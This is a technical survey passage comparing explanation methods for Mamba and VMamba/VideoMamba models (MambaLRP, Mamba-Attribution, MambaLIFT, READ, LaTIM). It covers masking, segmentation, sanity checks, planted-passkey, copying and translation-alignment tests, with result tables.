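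Gradients through the parameters can also give some parts of a network too much weight. In a transformer, Ali, Schnake and colleagues found that these gradients add or remove relevance according to how the attention scores vary with the values, so some heads count too much and others too little. Mamba's parameters cause a similar imbalance, and the errors can accumulate across the layers of a deep network. Holding the parameters constant introduces a consistent omission but removes this noise, and in practice the benefit seems to outweigh the omission.

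The omission may also have little effect on the masking test's result. In the three-token example, ranking by contribution ignores token 2's strong suppression of token 1 but still puts token 2 last, as the best order does.

The omission matters more for a token that helps the prediction mainly by changing how the model uses other tokens. Ali, Schnake and colleagues' rule for transformers assigns a token no relevance for its role as a query, which determines which tokens attention retrieves. The read parameter $C$ has a similar role in Mamba. If the last word of a question causes the layer to retrieve a date from earlier in the text, holding $C$ constant gives the date relevance but gives the word none for its role in retrieving it. Measuring such effects over a large change, as MambaLIFT does, could restore that relevance.

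## Where the tests disagree and what other tests add

On ViM-S, MambaLRP beats Mamba-Attribution in the pixel-masking test by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues but loses to it in the segmentation test by Ali and colleagues, which compares the maps with object masks. Mamba-Attribution used the S6-only matrix in both tests. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Measure | Mamba-Attribution | MambaLRP |
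|---|---|---|
| Masking, ΔA | 2.676 | 4.715 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 54.24 | 49.98 |
| Segmentation, mean average precision | 81.70 | 77.04 |
| Segmentation, pixel accuracy | 74.72 | 71.19 |

### Why the ranking reverses

The cut-off used for mIoU penalises MambaLRP's sparse maps, but that can't fully explain why MambaLRP trails. It also trails by 4.7 points on mean average precision, which doesn't use a cut-off, and there it scores below even plain rollout (80.78).

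Noise between neighbouring pixels may account for some of this gap. Interpolation makes the attention maps smooth, but MambaLRP scores each pixel separately, so two adjacent pixels on an elephant's ear can have very different ranks. Kakati and Puhan slightly blur pixel-level maps when displaying them to suppress this variation. Averaging MambaLRP's scores within each patch before comparing them with the masks would show how much the noise matters, but Ali and colleagues don't report doing so.

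Negative scores are another possible cause. MambaLRP's maps contain them, so anyone applying a cut-off has to decide what to do with them first. Suppose a photo has 100 patches, 40 of them on the object. A map gives 10 object patches a score of 5, another 20 a score of 0.4, and the last 10 a score of −2. Ten background patches also score −2, and the other 50 score 0. With the mean as the cut-off, the result depends heavily on the conversion:

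| Conversion | Cut-off | Object patches marked | Background patches marked | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 0.18 | 30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Set negative scores to zero | 0.58 | 10 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Take absolute values | 0.98 | 20 | 10 | 0.51 |

Ali and colleagues don't specify which conversion they used for the LRP map. For Mamba-Attribution, changing the treatment of negative products lowered mIoU by 5.5 to 6.1 points, more than MambaLRP's 4.3-point deficit. That change applied inside each layer, not to the finished map, so it's only a rough guide.

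Each team also ran the test that its own method won and used it to compare versions of that method. This probably didn't affect the masking ranking, since even MambaLRP's worst setting beat Mamba-Attribution. It could have affected the segmentation ranking, where Mamba-Attribution's lead is smaller than the spread among its variants' scores. The masking result is therefore more reliable, and masking also comes closer to testing faithfulness.

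Even tests of faithfulness can rank methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes several measures that aren't equivalent. One removes the top features, another keeps only the top features, and a third checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. A method designed to make its scores add up passes the third test automatically, so MambaLRP would have an advantage on that test regardless of how well it ranks tokens.

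### Comparisons that are still missing

The most useful missing experiment is a masking test that compares the full matrix $H$ with MambaLRP under one protocol. Switching from the S6-only matrix to $H$ improved Mamba-Attribution's masking score by 74%, and MambaLRP's score is 76% higher than that of S6-only Mamba-Attribution. These percentages aren't comparable because the first is based on accuracy and the second on logits, so either method could do better in a direct test.

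There is no such comparison for RWKV either. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their rule could handle RWKV's gates, but they test only Mamba. Adapting the method seems feasible, because RWKV's main operation is also a weighted sum of values. Holding the weights constant would make each token's share its weight times its value, as in S6.

The main tables in Ali et al., Wolf et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. have no error bars. Kakati and Puhan report them for VMamba, using 1,000 images, and the table gives ΔA with 95% confidence intervals.

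| Method | Smaller VMamba | Larger VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.23) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.05) |
| Integrated Gradients, average-colour baseline | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.53) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Basic LRP | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.06) | 0.88 (0.77 to 0.99) |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 (1.26 to 1.46) | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.17) |
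| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 2.54 (2.44 to 2.63) | 2.68 (2.59 to 2.78) |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 (3.78 to 3.97) | 3.72 (3.62 to 3.81) |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 (4.06 to 4.26) | 3.81 (3.71 to 3.91) |

The intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of the score. If scores for ViM-S vary about as much from image to image, MambaLRP's lead of 2.04 over Mamba-Attribution is far too large to be noise. But Kakati and Puhan don't include an implicit-attention method, so the lead has no published interval.

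Their results also show how much a poor setting can lower a baseline method's score. Changing the reference image from the average colour to noise raised Integrated Gradients' score about sixfold. MambaLRP's score can also depend on its settings. On the images used for tuning, switching from the plain convolution rule to the LRP-γ rule raised it from 1.89 to 3.85 on the smaller VMamba, but by less than 1% on ViM-S.

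*Less is More* (2025) reports masking results for the base version of Vision Mamba. Its method for finding a small set of important regions beat RISE, which estimates relevance from random masks, by 58.9% on deletion and 30.0% on insertion. This result doesn't show how implicit attention compares with other methods, because RISE doesn't use the model's internals.

### A close substitute on video

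The closest work to the missing comparison is on VideoMamba, which classifies video clips. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) calculates what each token contributes to the S6 state at the CLS position, which is used for classification. These contributions are the CLS row of the implicit attention matrix multiplied by the inputs. *READ* then applies the gate and the output projection, and scores each contribution by its effect on the chosen class. It adds these scores across blocks instead of multiplying the layers' matrices.

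The score is the area for restoring the most relevant regions minus the area for removing them, so it resembles ΔA. The spatial test ranks patches within each frame, and the temporal test ranks whole frames. The datasets are Something-Something V2 (hands manipulating objects), Kinetics-400 (human actions) and COIN (instructional videos).

| Method | Spatial, Something | Spatial, Kinetics | Spatial, COIN | Temporal, Something | Temporal, Kinetics | Temporal, COIN |
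|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 |
| Fixed map of the centre | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 |

MambaLRP ranks patches better than READ on all three datasets, while READ ranks frames better on two. When the test ranks patches and frames together, MambaLRP does better on all three. The fixed centre map, a control that the image papers lack, does better than a random ranking but far worse than either method, so centre bias explains little of their scores on these videos.

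The order reverses again when the methods are compared with human annotations. COIN's annotations mark when each step of a procedure happens. On VideoMamba-S, the frame READ ranks as most relevant falls inside the marked step in 53.3% of clips, compared with 47.3% for MambaLRP and 44.3% for a random choice. As with ViM-S, the method based on implicit attention agrees better with human labels, while MambaLRP does better in most of the masking tests.

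Trędowicz and colleagues left out Mamba-Attribution because the matrices for a 16-frame clip would take 1.3 terabytes. Computing only the CLS row would avoid this, but they argue that READ already computes that row, so the comparison wouldn't be independent. That is a good reason to skip raw attention but not rollout, which can pass a row back through the layers without storing the matrices.

They also ran the smoothing control that the segmentation test of the convolution lacks. READ moves credit back along the convolution's own weights, which scored better than shifting each score by one patch. Widening those weights with a Gaussian made the scores worse, so smoothing alone doesn't explain the benefit, at least for READ's masking scores. But on Something-Something V2, swapping the convolution weights between channels did just as well, so the benefit there seems to come from the general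 shape of the correction.

### Scrambling the weights

Masking tests can't always show whether a map depends on what the model learned. A map that outlines the most prominent object might score well on many photos even if it came from an edge detector. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a direct check, which is to replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

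Ali and colleagues don't report this check for rollout or Mamba-Attribution, and a published version for either is hard to find. The closest test is again by Trędowicz and colleagues, who randomised all of VideoMamba's weights and measured the correlation between the old and new maps. They describe their sanity checks as validating READ's attributions. Since READ begins with a row of the implicit attention matrix, their result is some evidence that the row depends on trained weights. The test doesn't cover rollout's averaging and multiplication.

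The decay in implicit attention would complicate the check. It favours patches near the CLS token even in an untrained model, because the decay factors lie between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are. Two maps could therefore correlate because both favour the same positions. Subtracting each model's average map before comparing them would leave only the part that varies with the photo.

Trędowicz and colleagues measured such a position effect by applying explanation methods to clips of pure noise. On the model for Something-Something V2, the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ. MambaLRP favoured early frames even though every frame was noise. The CLS token comes last in the backward scan, right after the first frame, so that frame's information has decayed least. A model might depend more on the first frame of a noise clip, in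 which case MambaLRP would be right to highlight it. Masking each frame of the noise clips in turn would help settle this.

They also compared the maps for two different classes on the same clip. Rollout would fail this check because it ignores the class and so gives both classes the same map.

Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. A method that generated random maps using the weights as the seed would pass the weight randomisation check, even though its maps would be useless.

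### Planting the answer

Another approach is to hide a known piece of evidence in the input and check whether the map highlights it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues inserted a passkey, a short number, into repeated filler sentences. They then asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, to complete a sentence stating the passkey. They placed the number at eleven depths in contexts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

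Passkey retrieval is usually measured by whether the model answers correctly. The MambaLRP paper adds a second measure, explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which checks whether the passkey's position is among the top two tokens in MambaLRP's map. It uses two because MambaLRP usually ranks the token just before the answer first and the evidence second. The paper reports that MambaLRP located the passkey accurately, which is very unlikely to happen by luck among 2,048 tokens. It didn't run the attention maps on this test, so the result doesn't show which kind of method is better.

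MambaLRP gave a different result in one example, where the passkey was 6300 and the text also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model processes this number as two tokens, "6" and "300". It produced the correct "300", but MambaLRP assigned the relevance to the "300" in the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

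That may be true, but the evidence is MambaLRP's own map, as with the watermark on ViM-S. Changing the room number to 6400 and leaving the passkey unchanged would test it. If the model then answered "400", it was using the room number. If it still answered "300", the map was probably wrong, or the model could use either the room number or the passkey.

With any planted evidence, as in this example, a low retrieval score can mean either that the map missed the evidence or that the model used something else. The score can't establish both that the model used the passkey and that the map is faithful, because testing either one requires assuming the other.

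A better design would make the planted number the only possible source of the answer. The number would be random and appear only once, and changing it would have to change the output. Even then, a faithful map might give more relevance to the word "passkey" in the question than to the number, because that word determines what the model retrieves.

### LaTIM's token-to-token maps

A copying task comes close to this design, because the model can't know what to write without the original. Pitorro and Treviso used one to evaluate LaTIM, the method that measures the vector each token adds to a layer's output. LaTIM produces a score for every pair of tokens in a layer. To find how much of the output at position $i$ came from token $j$, it follows the token through the Mamba block:

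1. The short convolution spreads token $j$ over its own position and the next few. LaTIM applies SiLU to each token's part separately, which is an approximation. The result, $\varphi_{m \leftarrow j}$, is the part of the S6 input at position $m$ that came from token $j$.
2. The implicit attention entries carry each part from position $m$ to position $i$, separately for each channel.
3. The gate scales the channels, and the output projection mixes them.

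Together, these steps give

$$T_i(x_j) = W_{\text{out}} \Big( z_i \odot \sum_{m=j}^{i} \hat\alpha_{i,m} \odot \varphi_{m \leftarrow j} \Big) .$$

Here $\hat\alpha_{i,m}$ is the vector of all channels' entries for positions $i$ and $m$, including S6's direct connection when $m = i$, and $z_i$ is the gate. Summing $T_i(x_j)$ over all tokens gives the layer's output, apart from biases and the error from SiLU. Mamba-2 also normalises the gated output, and LaTIM holds that scaling constant.

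LaTIM offers several ways to turn the token's vector into a score. The simplest score is the vector's length. ALTI subtracts the vector from the output and measures how much the output shrinks. It then sets negative results to zero and rescales the scores to sum to one. ALTI-Logit measures how far the vector points towards the predicted word and traces this back through the earlier layers.

The choice of measure can change which token gets the credit. Suppose token 1 contributes $(4, 0)$ and token 2 contributes $(-1, 1)$, so the output is $(3, 1)$, and only the second coordinate raises the score of the predicted word. The contributions have lengths 4 and 1.41. ALTI gives all the credit to token 1, because removing token 2 wouldn't make the output smaller. For a single layer, ALTI-Logit gives all the credit to token 2.

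For the copying task, Pitorro and Treviso trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens. The correct map has high scores along three diagonals, which link each copied token to its original and the original's neighbours. For translation, they fine-tuned larger models and compared the maps with word alignments, which match each translated word to its source word. The table gives results for the original Mamba, using the 130-million-parameter model for translation. "Mamba-Attention" uses the implicit attention weights without gradients.

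| Method | Copying, AUC | Copying, average precision | German, manual alignments | German, automatic alignments | French, automatic alignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| LaTIM, length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
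| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

For copying, higher AUC is better. AUC here is the probability that a correct token outranks an incorrect one (0.5 is chance), not the area under a masking curve. The translation columns give alignment error, where lower is better.

Pitorro and Treviso, who had no stake in either MambaLRP or the attention maps, got mixed results when they compared them. Mamba-Attribution clearly beats MambaLRP on both copying measures in the table, but MambaLRP has a lower error in every translation column. LaTIM's scores for pairs of tokens were better than the attention maps' on both tasks, mostly by a wide margin. LaTIM uses the same attention entries, so much of the maps' poor performance on translation probably comes from leaving out the input values and averaging the channels.

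MambaLRP was at a disadvantage in these tests. It passes relevance through the whole network, whereas Pitorro and Treviso took the maps for the copying task from the layer where they had seen the model learn to copy. For translation, they used the best layer for the attention maps and for two versions of LaTIM. Among the methods that combine all the layers, MambaLRP had a lower error than ALTI-Logit in every translation comparison. The error of LaTIM's length score was only 0.04 lower than MambaLRP's on the manual alignments.

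MambaLRP's AUC of 0.40 is below chance, which suggests that it consistently ranks another token above the original one. That token may be the one just before the answer, as in the passkey test. To copy the next token, a model needs its current position in the string, which it can get from the last token it wrote. If so, MambaLRP could be faithful and still score badly, because the reference map omits the last token's role in tracking position.

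Pitorro and Treviso call the copying test a faithfulness evaluation, and the term fits it better than it fits the alignment test, because a translation model can sometimes predict a word without using the aligned source word. After writing "United", for example, it might predict "States" from its knowledge of English alone, but the reference alignment would still link "States" to "Staaten". The automatic reference alignments are also the output of another program.

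On Mamba-2, the length score reached an AUC of 0.98 for copying, compared with 0.79 for both attention methods. In a 370-million-parameter model, the error from the SiLU approximation grows from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third, so LaTIM's maps of late layers warrant more caution.

Pitorro and Treviso also used LaTIM to study why Mamba-2 fails at retrieval. In one example with several keys in the text, the model gave 4612365 instead of 5661907. The map showed that the model did not focus consistently on the right key. This is a plausible explanation for the error, but here too the map is the only evidence for it.

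### Interventions inside the model

Researchers can also change a component of the network directly and compare the effect with what the explanation predicts. Kakati and Puhan replaced parts of VMamba's S6 computation with their values for a reference image, then compared each drop in the class score with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to that part. With noise references, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the content entering the state and −0.09 for the selection parameters. So MambaLIFT largely failed to predict the effects of these replacements, despite its high masking scores. The negative relevance it gives to the selection parameters in many blocks is therefore weak evidence that they count against the class.

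Trędowicz and colleagues ran VideoMamba on one clip with the gate values from another, and it predicted the second clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something V2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they swapped S6's step size, write and read parameters instead, it did so in at most 2% of pairs. This supports including the gate in the implicit attention matrix, as $H$ does and the S6-only matrix doesn't. The S6 parameters may still be important, because with the wrong ones the model's output matched neither clip closely. The experiment covers only 40 pairs per dataset.

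As a practical test, Ali and colleagues used explanations from a Mamba model with 790 million parameters to improve prompts automatically. Accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.1% on Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, from 40.1% to 44.3% on formal fallacies, and from 52.1% to 53.6% on common-sense questions. They compared this only with ordinary prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the explanations. Adding randomly chosen words in the same format might have helped too.
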